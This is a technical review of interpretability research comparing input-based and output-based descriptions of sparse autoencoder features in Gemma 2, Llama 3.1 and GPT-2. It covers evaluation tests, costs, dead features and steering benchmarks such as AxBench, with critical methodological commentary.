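Gur-Arieh and colleagues test each description twice. The *input test* checks whether it predicts what activates the feature:

1. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones.
2. The model under study processes all ten sentences, and a program records the feature's highest activation in each.
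3. The description passes if the average for the first five is higher than the average for the other five.

A description passes if even one token activates the feature, provided the feature stays inactive on the unrelated sentences. It fails if the feature is inactive on all ten sentences. A wrong description of a rarely active feature will therefore nearly always fail, but a wrong description of a neuron that responds to almost any text should pass about half the time, so pass rates for features and neurons are not directly comparable.

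The *output test* checks whether the description fits what the model writes under steering:

1. The model continues three short openings, "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:", for up to 25 tokens each.
2. It does this with the feature clamped at four values, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 texts. The values are chosen to shift the next-token probabilities by KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5 (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another).
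3. The model produces two more sets in the same way, each by steering with a different, randomly chosen feature.
4. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, reads the description and all three sets and must pick the set that fits best. The description passes if the judge picks the right one, so random guessing would pass a third of the time.

One of the descriptions was "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". The model wrote about an opioid epidemic and a migration crisis when the feature was clamped to a positive value, and about software development and the release dates of two films when it was clamped to a negative value. Only half of each set shows what the feature promotes, which makes the judge's task harder.

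The task is easier because the alternatives are two random features, which will usually concern other subjects. A vague description can pass if it points to roughly the right subject, so the test doesn't measure how precise a description is.

Stronger steering would not have helped much. On 800 Gemma features, KL targets of 0.5 and 1 gave similar scores, but more of the text broke down. One feature for buying and downloading made the model repeat "purchase" over and over.

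Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the judge with three graduate students on 100 features, and a statistical test supported using the judge in place of human annotators. Separately, six students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. They preferred MaxAct for inputs, VocabProj for outputs and the combination for both together, although VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs than in the automatic test.

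### Results by model and feature type

The main experiment covered 9,600 autoencoder features from three models and 2,560 MLP neurons from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The first table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the output test, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three, Raw | All three, Concat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
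| Gemma 2 2B, residual | 49.2 ± 2.2 | 56.5 ± 2.2 | 54.9 ± 2.2 | 64.9 ± 2.1 | 66.9 ± 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 35.1 ± 2.1 | 37.2 ± 2.1 | 40.3 ± 2.2 | 48.7 ± 2.2 | 49.9 ± 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual | 71.8 ± 2.6 | 64.2 ± 2.8 | 72.0 ± 2.6 | 71.2 ± 2.6 | 75.4 ± 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6 ± 2.9 | 48.2 ± 2.9 | 53.1 ± 2.9 | 51.6 ± 2.9 | 55.5 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 42.8 ± 2.3 | 43.4 ± 2.3 | 47.2 ± 2.4 | 46.9 ± 2.4 |
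| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0 ± 2.8 | 38.3 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 2.8 | 37.1 ± 2.8 | 37.2 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 45.8 ± 1.9 | 43.8 ± 1.9 | 41.8 ± 1.9 | 44.6 ± 1.9 |

These percentages overstate how well the descriptions work, because the judge can also pick the right texts by guessing. If the judge guesses at random whenever a description doesn't help, the descriptions of Gemma's residual features would have identified the right texts about 24% of the time with MaxAct, 35% with VocabProj and 50% with Concat. MaxAct descriptions of MLP features in Gemma and GPT-2 were no better than chance, within the margin of error.

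The output-centric methods' results against MaxAct vary on this test, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that they beat it across all models. VocabProj is clearly ahead of MaxAct for Gemma's residual features and Llama's neurons, but clearly behind for Llama's residual features. In the other four rows, the intervals overlap. TokenChange is clearly ahead of MaxAct in three rows and never clearly behind, so it seems a safer choice than VocabProj. VocabProj is weakest in early layers, as expected of a method that ignores later layers.

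MLP features score lower than residual features in all three models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this is because MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which may make their features harder to steer with. But the clamp values in the test are adjusted to produce the same KL divergence for every feature, so a weak effect can't be the whole explanation. The change in the text must also be harder to recognize from the description.

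Combining all three kinds of evidence gives the highest scores for Gemma and Llama autoencoder features. The gain is large for Gemma, but for Llama the lead over TokenChange is within the margin of error. But for Gemma's residual features, adding activating passages to the VocabProj prompt lowered the output score from 56.5% to 52.0%, while adding the TokenChange list instead raised it to 63.0%. Concat may also benefit because the judge sees three descriptions and needs only one to match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report a control that joins three separate MaxAct descriptions, which would show how much this matters.

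On the input test, the activating passages are much more useful:

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three, Raw | All three, Concat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual | 56.6 ± 2.2 | 50.1 ± 2.2 | 44.7 ± 2.2 | 66.6 ± 2.1 | 57.7 ± 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 1.8 | 22.3 ± 1.8 | 55.7 ± 2.2 | 31.6 ± 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual | 30.3 ± 2.7 | 18.2 ± 2.2 | 21.4 ± 2.4 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 28.5 ± 2.6 |
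| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 ± 2.9 | 20.2 ± 2.3 | 25.4 ± 2.5 | 62.7 ± 2.8 | 39.1 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.4 ± 2.3 | 23.7 ± 2.0 | 25.4 ± 2.1 | 60.4 ± 2.3 | 42.4 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 ± 2.9 | 6.3 ± 1.4 | 6.1 ± 1.4 | 50.2 ± 2.9 | 24.4 ± 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 ± 1.4 | 71.2 ± 1.8 | 74.0 ± 1.7 | 86.2 ± 1.3 | 84.9 ± 1.4 |

VocabProj trails MaxAct by only 6.5 points for Gemma's residual features, but by about 36 points for Llama's MLP features. A token list can therefore replace activating passages for some dictionaries but not for others.

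Adding token lists to the activating passages in a single prompt (Raw) raised the input score for every group of autoencoder features. EleutherAI had found no such benefit, and the difference may come from the scoring. Gemini has to use the description's words in its sentences, and one activating token can be enough to pass, so a longer description gives Gemini more chances to include one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Detection also counts passages that a description wrongly includes, so it penalizes overly broad descriptions.

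The neuron results show that a better input-centric description doesn't necessarily describe the output better. The research lab Transluce generated several candidate descriptions for each neuron from activating examples and kept the one that best predicted its activations. These descriptions passed the input test 89.8% of the time, the highest rate of any method, but passed the output test only 39.0% of the time, compared with 45.8% for VocabProj.

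Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy and say that the output-centric methods and the combinations are sensitive to how the explainer's prompt is worded. The confidence intervals don't cover variation from prompt wording. Token lists also can't describe a concept that the vocabulary has no words for, such as a position in the text.

### Intervention scoring

A pass or fail doesn't show how well a description fits the steered text. Paulo and colleagues use a graded measure, *intervention scoring*, which asks how much more likely the description becomes after a language model has read steered text instead of ordinary text:

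$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the description, $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a continuation generated while steering with the feature, and $g$ is one generated without steering. If the scoring model gives the description "numbers" a probability of 1% after ordinary text and 3% after steered text, the contribution to the score is $\ln 3$, about 1.1.

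For each feature, they take 40 passages where it is active and cut each off at the first token that activates the feature. Ten go to the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, along with the tokens whose probabilities rise most under steering in each passage. The explainer summarizes them in a short phrase. For the other 30, the model writes up to eight more tokens with and without steering, and a second copy of Llama estimates the probability of the phrase. This evidence is similar to TokenChange's, but comes from contexts where the feature is naturally active.

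Strong steering can make any feature easy to describe, because the model produces the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only at the same average KL divergence. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real features scored higher than features of a randomly initialized autoencoder, and real features' own descriptions scored higher than descriptions shuffled between features. Scores for real features were higher in later layers, while random features were hard to describe at every layer.

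Paulo and colleagues also found a slight negative correlation at layer 32 between intervention scores and fuzzing scores. Features that were hard to describe from activating text tended to be somewhat easier to describe by their effect. One such feature makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but its inputs have no simple description.

Each feature had two descriptions, one based on activating text and scored by fuzzing, the other based on steering and scored by intervention. The correlation between the two scores therefore concerns which features are easy to describe in each way, and doesn't mean that a description that predicts activations well will tend to predict steering badly. There was little correlation in early layers, because nearly all the intervention scores there were small. There was also little in the last layer, for reasons that are unclear.

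### What each method costs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated the computation needed to gather evidence for every MLP neuron in Gemma 2 2B. MaxAct takes about $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ operations on a sample of 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, the sample size Neuronpedia uses. VocabProj takes $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, about 140 times fewer. For autoencoder features, they expect all these figures to be roughly ten times higher.

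Their figure for TokenChange is lower still, at $9.9 \times 10^{13}$, but it can't cover every neuron. MaxAct runs the model once over 3.2 million tokens and records all the neurons in that pass. TokenChange clamps one neuron at a time, so it has to run the model again for each. At 1,024 tokens for each of about 240,000 neurons, it needs about 245 million tokens, 77 times as many as MaxAct. The published figure is enough for the runs of about eight neurons.

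TokenChange therefore takes less compute than MaxAct for a handful of features but more for a whole dictionary, unless MaxAct searches a much larger corpus. VocabProj takes little compute in both cases. All the methods also need an explainer model, and EleutherAI put the cost of using GPT-4o mini at $160 per million features at July 2024 prices.

### Reviving "dead" features

Some features never activate on the text that researchers have tried, so MaxAct has no examples from which to describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these *dead* features make up as much as 29% of some Gemma 2 autoencoders. The vocabulary projection still gives a token list for each dead feature, and the team tested whether these lists could help find text that activates the features.

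They sampled 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia classed as dead. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on its output-centric descriptions, and a program built 1,450 sequences from the tokens listed by VocabProj and TokenChange. Each sequence began with the special token that marks the start of a text. About 400 sequences contained one listed token, and the rest contained two to 32. A feature counted as revived if any of the 1,600 prompts activated it.

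This revived 491 residual features (62%) and 85 MLP features (9.1%). In 73% of the successful cases, the start token plus a single listed token was enough. Sentences written by Gemini succeeded in 12%.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report no baseline with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so it isn't clear that the lists helped. With hundreds of single-token prompts per feature, some may have activated it by chance. A prompt with only the start token and one other token is also unusual input. According to Paulo and colleagues, the training of these autoencoders left out activations on the start token, so a response there would mean little. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't mention excluding such responses. The experiment does show that many features classed as dead can activate.

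Changing the corpus can also activate features that seemed inactive, without any token lists. In a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never activated on a 10-million-token sample of web text. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% stayed inactive.

The features that activated on Gemini's sentences are better evidence for the lists, though there were only 70 of them. One, in layer 23, has a token list about games and players, which the explainer described as "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". It activated on a prompt about player agency and branching narratives. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered with the feature, the model wrote about game tutorials, game balance and a night of bowling.

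## How the inputs that activate a feature differ from the outputs it promotes

The text that activates a feature and the tokens it promotes often share a theme. To see how often, Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma Scope features, 50 from the residual stream and 50 from MLP layers. They left out TokenChange because its descriptions tended to resemble VocabProj's.

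### Four relations between the two descriptions

| Relation | Share | Example | Activating text | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | layer 3 MLP, feature 4878 | storytelling genres, such as horror, drama and fantasy | storytelling genres, especially drama, horror and suspense |
| Composition | 23% | layer 19 MLP, feature 5635 | political events and milestones | days, weeks, weekends and months |
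| Abstraction | 23% | layer 21 residual, feature 10714 | bird species and wildlife activities | birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | layer 19 MLP, feature 1450 | notable locations, organizations or events | self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

In a *composition*, the two descriptions cover different aspects of the feature and are more informative together. For example, one feature fires on business competition and promotes words about war. The political feature may help the model state when an event took place. In an *abstraction*, the promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating text. The bird example is a doubtful case because birdwatching is no broader than wildlife. If we count abstractions as agreement, the two descriptions agree on the subject for 64% of the features.

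The example of unrelated descriptions is also doubtful, because both descriptions are vague. The TokenChange description of feature 1450 mentions the term "general" and its context, so the explainer model may have turned a list of tokens like "general" into a theme of generalization and philosophy. A plainer description, such as "the word 'general'", might fit text about organizations well.

The 13% comes from only 100 features, so sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 8% to 21%. How the features were selected probably matters more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered only descriptions that passed both the input test and the output test. This rule excludes features whose MaxAct description fits only their inputs and whose VocabProj description fits only their outputs, which are the clearest cases of disagreement. Most of their descriptions of Gemma features had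 failed at least one test in the main experiment, so most features were ineligible, and the share with unrelated descriptions is probably higher among all features than in this sample. However, the rule also removes wrong descriptions, which would have inflated the disagreement.

### Input score and output score

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compare tokens directly, without written descriptions. They calculate two scores from $\ell$, the list of the top 20 tokens in a feature's vocabulary projection.

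The *input score* measures how often the feature activates on the tokens in its own list. They take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the most strongly activating token in each. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the score is the share that also appear in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

Repeated tokens evidently count separately. One feature scores 0.822, which fits 37 matches in 45 sentences but would be impossible if each of the 20 listed tokens could count only once. A feature that fires on the same word in every sentence can therefore score 1.

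The *output score* measures whether steering makes the listed tokens more likely. The model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the experimenter raises the feature's activation by ten times the activation of the prompt's most active feature. Let $\ell^*$ be the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction, $r$ its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

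$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\Big)\,p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The factor in brackets makes almost no difference. A token with probability $p$ has a rank $r$ of at most $1/p$, so $r \times p$ is at most 1 and the factor lowers $P$ by at most $1/|V|$, which is 0.000004 for Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The listed tokens are usually very unlikely after the neutral prompt, so in practice the output score is the probability that the steered model gives to the most likely of the 20 tokens.

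One token can therefore account for the whole score, even if it is at the bottom of the list. A feature that strongly promotes tokens outside its list scores close to zero. The output score measures whether the projection correctly identifies the feature's effect, so a low score doesn't mean the effect is small.

### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 residual features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores fall to near zero and output scores rise. Between these regions, both scores are low. Few features score high on both, and most are close to zero on at least one.

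The high scores at the two ends match the U-shaped curve that Liu and Deng found for coherent token lists in Gemma. Arad and colleagues suggest that the low-scoring features in the middle layers play intermediate roles, neither tied to particular input tokens nor strongly promoting output tokens. But both scores depend on the same token list, so if the projection returns the wrong tokens, both will be near zero regardless of what the feature detects or promotes. This probably explains some of the low scores, since the projection also did badly in the middle layers of Gemma 3 1B when Lee and colleagues compared it with steering.

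For features with high input scores, the list of "promoted tokens" is a list of the tokens that activate the feature. One feature in layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the symbol Δ in formulas and has an input score of 0.867. Its top tokens include "deltas", "Delta" and "DeltaTime". Arad and colleagues use coherent lists like this one to answer the concern that the logit lens is uninterpretable in early layers. But in the feature's activating passages, the symbol is followed by a variable such as V, z or T, so it would be wrong to read the list as a prediction of the model's next word.

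This use of the input score depends on tied embeddings. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose embeddings are untied, a feature that fires only on "primary" could have an input score of zero. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 and note that other models and autoencoders need testing. For an untied model, a better way to find features that detect tokens is to compare the encoder direction with the input embeddings, as Liu and Deng do.

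The input test results in the previous section fit this explanation. VocabProj descriptions predicted activating text much better for residual features than for MLP features in Gemma and GPT-2, but not in Llama. An MLP layer's output, unlike the residual stream, doesn't have to contain the current token's embedding. This comparison is hard to interpret, though, because MaxAct descriptions also did unusually badly on Llama's residual features.

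### Why a feature for "primary" makes the model write "school"

Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with two features that have equally clear token lists, using the opening "She saw a".

| | Feature 9508, layer 8 | Feature 8827, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Top five tokens | forms of "primary" | forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Weak steering | a woman dressed in black | a woman dressed in black |
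| Moderate steering | a teacher who taught her son | a girl whose hair was a mess |
| Strong steering | "school", over and over | "hair", over and over |

The projection is right about feature 8827 and wrong about feature 9508, which makes the model write "school" although the top of its list contains only forms of "primary". Arad and colleagues observe that the model writes as if the previous word had been "primary". The likely mechanism has four steps:

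1. On ordinary text, feature 9508 is active where the current token is "primary". Its decoder direction represents that fact in the residual stream.
2. Because Gemma's embeddings are tied, projecting this direction through the unembedding returns "primary" itself.
3. The model's task at that position is to predict the *next* token. The 17 layers after layer 8 use the information that the current word is "primary" to work out what usually follows it, and "school" is a common answer.
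4. Steering adds the same direction at a position where the current word is really "a". The later layers respond much as they would to "primary" and favour "school". The feature stays on for the next token too, so the model continues from "primary" again and repeats itself.

Feature 9508 directly raises the logit of "primary" every time the model reads that word. But "primary primary" almost never occurs in text, so the later layers must have learned to cancel or outweigh this effect. The feature's indirect effect on "primary" is therefore probably negative. Its direct effect on "school" is small and its indirect effect is large, so the projection misses most of the total effect on that token.

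This account is an inference from the steered text. One could test it by comparing the model's predictions under steering with its ordinary predictions after the word "primary". If the account is right, many of the same tokens should be likely in both cases.

The moderate setting may also have had an effect. Arad and colleagues label its text as showing no steering effect, but the woman in black has become a teacher. This could be a coincidence, since there is only one sentence to go on. If steering caused the change, the feature could steer text toward schooling, which the top of its token list doesn't show.

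Feature 9508 also shows a gap in the output test. A judge given the description "the word 'primary'" and three sets of texts, one of them about schools, would probably pick the right set, so the description would pass even though the feature doesn't promote the word. Some of the 41% of features with similar descriptions may also have a token list that repeats the input and steered text on a related subject. In a model with tied embeddings, agreement between the two descriptions of an early feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature promotes the tokens in its list.

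### Hybrid features and word pairs

A few features, which we can call *hybrid*, have both a high input score and a high output score. It would be natural to assume that they detect a word and also promote it. The examples from Gemma 2 2B suggest otherwise:

| Layer and feature | Most of the list | Token in the steered text | Its place in the list | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
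| 3, 6824 | forms of "have" | been | 10th | 0.911 | 0.126 |
| 13, 9105 | forms of "enter" | into | 18th | 0.778 | 0.387 |
| 17, 15607 | forms of "long" | term | 16th | 0.867 | 0.354 |
| 18, 6820 | forms of "contact" | lenses | 18th | 0.867 | 0.215 |
| 20, 448 | forms of "mission" | statement | 7th | 0.867 | 0.299 |

The text repeats a word that commonly follows the detected one, as in "contact lenses" or "mission statement". These features behave like feature 9508, except that their lists already include the likely next word. The list for feature 448 also contains "Impossible" and "Viejo", which follow "Mission" in the names of a film series and a Californian city. Its decoder direction seems to represent both the current word and several possible next words.

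The continuation is easy to miss. A dashboard that lists ten tokens would not show "into", "term" or "lenses". The output score doesn't show the difference either, because a word at the bottom of the list counts as much as one at the top.

To check this pattern on more features, Arad and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

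$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If "contact" made up one word in 10,000 and "lenses" one in 100,000, they would occur together by chance in one in a billion word pairs. If they occurred together in one in a million, that would be 1,000 times the chance rate, and the PMI, using natural logarithms, would be about 6.9. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together as often as expected by chance.

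For each feature, Arad and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the top token in its list and a token generated under steering. The average PMI was negative for features with an output score of at least 0.1 and an input score below 0.1. Arad and colleagues attribute this to successful steering, which generates the top token itself, since a word rarely follows itself. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had much higher PMI, whether their output score was high or low. This supports the idea that steering with a token-detecting feature tends to produce words that often appear with the detected word. Arad and colleagues conclude that hybrid features may be worse for steering than their output scores suggest.

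The analysis covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model because it uses a ready-made PMI table and drops pairs that aren't in it. Words that never occur together have no finite PMI, so the analysis would miss features whose steered text has no connection with their token list. It can't show how common the "primary school" pattern is among all token-detecting features.

### When a disagreement is informative

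The descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs may differ because the feature responds to one thing and promotes another, or because one description is poor. Running both descriptions through both of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests helps to distinguish these cases.

| MaxAct description passes | VocabProj description passes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| input test only | output test only | the feature detects one thing and promotes another |
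| both tests | neither test | the token list, or the description of it, is poor |
| neither test | both tests | the description of the activating text is poor |
| neither test | neither test | neither description is reliable enough to compare |

A useless description passes the output test a third of the time by luck, so one run isn't enough. Repeating the test with new steered text and new random features would make it less likely that a useless description passes every time. If each guess were independent, it would pass five times in a row only once in 243 attempts on average.

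It also helps to have a second explainer model describe the same evidence. Neuronpedia lists three explanations for feature 9252 in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. Two come from the same method, which uses both activating text and top logits, but from different versions of Google's Gemini. One is "Two or three letter word beginnings" and the other is "clins, splurges, PlGF, class, names". The second may just be a list of examples of the pattern the first describes, since its first four items all begin with one or two consonants followed by an "l". The third explanation, from a method that uses only activating text, also mentions letter combinations, so here the choice of explainer model made more difference than the choice of evidence.

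For features in later layers, the words that come right after the activating token are worth comparing with the promoted tokens, as Geva and colleagues did for the value vectors of feed-forward layers. If those next words are often among the promoted tokens, the two descriptions are consistent, because the feature responds to a context and promotes what comes next. Feature 8827 promotes "hair" but was never most active on any of the 20 tokens in its list, so it may respond to words that often come before "hair". A description based only on the activating tokens could miss this.

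A disagreement between the token-based description and the one based on activating text is least informative when the token list has no clear theme, as is common in the middle layers, because the explainer model will usually give one anyway. Similarly, vague wording in a description based on activating text, such as "in various contexts" in the MaxAct description of feature 1450, may mean that the activating text has no clear theme.

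If the difference remains after these checks, a single description can cover both the inputs and the outputs. The Ensemble Raw prompt gives the explainer model the example of a neuron that activates on present-tense verbs ending in "-ing" and then outputs words about direction or movement. Feature 9508 could accurately be described as firing on "primary" and making the model continue as if it had just read that word.

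## Choosing features to steer by their effect on output

Steering a model toward a concept requires choosing a feature, and most people still choose by activation. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which introduces a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes two common methods, neither of which measures a feature's effect on the output. One is to compare features' activations on text with and without the target property and pick the features with the largest difference. The other is to search descriptions that a language model has written from passages that activate each feature.

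An accurate output-centric description can pass Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test even if the feature is useless for steering, for instance because it makes the model repeat one word. Arad and colleagues used their output score to test a separate claim, that an output measure can identify the features worth steering with.

### Filtering features by output score

The output score is roughly the probability that the steered model gives to the most likely of a feature's top 20 projected tokens after one neutral prompt. If the score is useful, the features left after dropping the low-scoring ones should steer better on average than the full set.

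Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B with each feature after 50 short openings such as "She saw a", generating up to 20 tokens each time. They measured success as the average number of listed tokens per text, counting repeats. They tried 12 steering strengths for each feature and discarded strengths with a success above 3, because stronger steering tends to make the text incoherent. From the rest, they chose the strength with the highest ratio of success to *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text.

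Without filtering, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens. Removing the roughly 60% of features with an output score below 0.01 raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

High output scores occur mostly in late layers, so the filter might have worked only by picking features from those layers. To check this, Arad and colleagues repeated the test using only layers 16 to 25 of the smaller model and 24 to 41 of the larger one. The average without filtering was then about 0.8, and the features with the highest output scores again reached 1.1 to 1.4. Choosing late layers therefore accounts for some of the improvement, but filtering by output score improves the results further.

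The test is partly circular, because it measures success by counting the same 20 tokens that define the score. The scoring prompt, "In my experience,", is also one of the 50 openings. The result shows that one measurement at high strength predicts how often the listed tokens appear after other prompts, usually at lower strengths. It doesn't show that the text is good or about the intended concept. A feature that steers reliably toward words outside its list counts as a failure.

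The rule for choosing the strength also favours features with high output scores. If no listed token appears at any strength, the ratio is always zero and the rule can't distinguish between strengths. All three published examples of features with an output score of zero use the weakest setting, 0.2, at which many features would probably have no visible effect. The listed tokens for one of these features are forms of "engineer", but the model continued "Funny thing is," with a remark about buying leather shoes. By contrast, a feature for crime and corruption, with an output score of 0.451 and a strength of 1.6, made the model write about a man who would have a murder on his conscience.

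The token list comes from the weights alone, but calculating the output score also requires running the model. Arad and colleagues report an average of six seconds per feature on one graphics processor. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 27 hours.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced *AxBench*, a benchmark that scores steered text against a written concept instead of a token list. They used two layers from each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so every concept comes with a feature that is supposed to represent it.

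The steered model responds to ten ordinary instructions per concept, at 14 strengths. A language model then gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

- *concept*, for how well the response includes the concept
- *instruction*, for how closely it relates to what the user asked
- *fluency*, for how natural the text is

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

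Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A model that just repeats "hair" therefore scores zero, no matter how clearly the concept is present. Five of the instructions are used to choose the best steering strength for each concept, and the reported score comes from the other five.

| Method | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average, both models |
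|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to include the concept scores more than five times as high as steering with an autoencoder feature. Steering with the *difference of means*, the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it, also scores higher than steering with an autoencoder feature.

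The last row shows a direct test of choosing features by activation. For each concept, Wu and colleagues replaced the original feature with the one whose activations best separated labelled examples of the concept from other text. The new features steered slightly worse than the originals, although they were much better at detecting the concepts. Their average AUROC, a measure of classification on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.917, compared with 0.695 for the originals.

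A low AxBench score doesn't always mean a feature is bad for steering, because the concept assigned to the feature may be wrong. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the low scores to Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract meanings. These labels also tend to describe the text that activates a feature, while the benchmark rates the text the feature produces.

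Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, estimated how often the concept a feature responds to differs from the one it promotes. They built an agent that refines descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs through repeated experiments, and examined 215 features of Gemma 2 2B for which both descriptions passed their tests. Only 29% had the same concept for input and output. Another 64% had different but related concepts, such as a feature that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The other 7% had no clear connection, such as a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". Two human annotators agreed on this three-way classification for only 70% of a sample, so the shares are approximate. If AxBench used "progress" as the concept for the feature that promotes British forms, successful steering would probably still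 get a concept rating of zero.

### The effect of filtering on AxBench scores

Arad and colleagues ran the benchmark's concepts for Gemma 2 9B and averaged the scores of the features above each threshold.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

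They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, comparing their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues published. Those comparisons give factors of 2.9 and 3.4. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, the factors are only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Their unfiltered scores were already higher than the published ones, so the rest of the increase must come from differences in how the two teams ran the benchmark.

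Arad and colleagues suggest the cause could be their different sample of instructions or the instability of a language model as judge. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. The order of averaging is another likely cause. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the five responses and then take the harmonic mean, which always gives an equal or higher score.

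For example, suppose one fluent response clearly expresses the concept but ignores the instruction (ratings 2, 0 and 2), and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept (0, 2 and 2). AxBench's method gives both responses zero. Averaging each rating across the two responses first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2, although neither response both expresses the concept and follows the instruction.

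These differences also affect the comparison with other methods, whose scores come from the original benchmark. At layer 31, the filtered features scored 0.470 against ReFT-r1's 0.401, but the unfiltered features already scored 0.387. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues report reaching 90.7% of the best method's performance, which is consistent with using LoRA's score of 0.602 as the baseline. The figure would be 86.7% relative to ReFT-r1's 0.630, the best score of any method that works on the model's internal activations.

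The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is fairer, because both are scored with the same judge, instructions and averaging. AxBench's ratings also avoid the circularity of the first experiment, since the judge never sees the token list. But the list still affects the scores, because Arad and colleagues again chose each feature's strength by the ratio of listed tokens to perplexity. AxBench uses the judge's ratings for this choice. A feature that steers toward the right concept with words outside its list may have been tested at the wrong strength. Some of the filter's benefit may therefore come from removing features for which the strength rule doesn't work.

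### How many concepts are left

Filtering raises the average partly by leaving some concepts without a feature, which doesn't help someone who wants to steer toward one of those concepts. Arad and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 concepts per layer still have a feature at each threshold. Their figure of 60% removed at 0.01 comes from the first experiment, which covered all layers, and the share removed probably differs a lot between layers 20 and 31.

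The layer 20 scores suggest that few features may be left there after filtering. Raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the average score from 0.373 to 0.338, so the features it removes must have steered better on average than those it keeps. Raising it again to 0.1 increases the average to 0.546. Such swings are common when few features are left, and the published scores have no confidence intervals.

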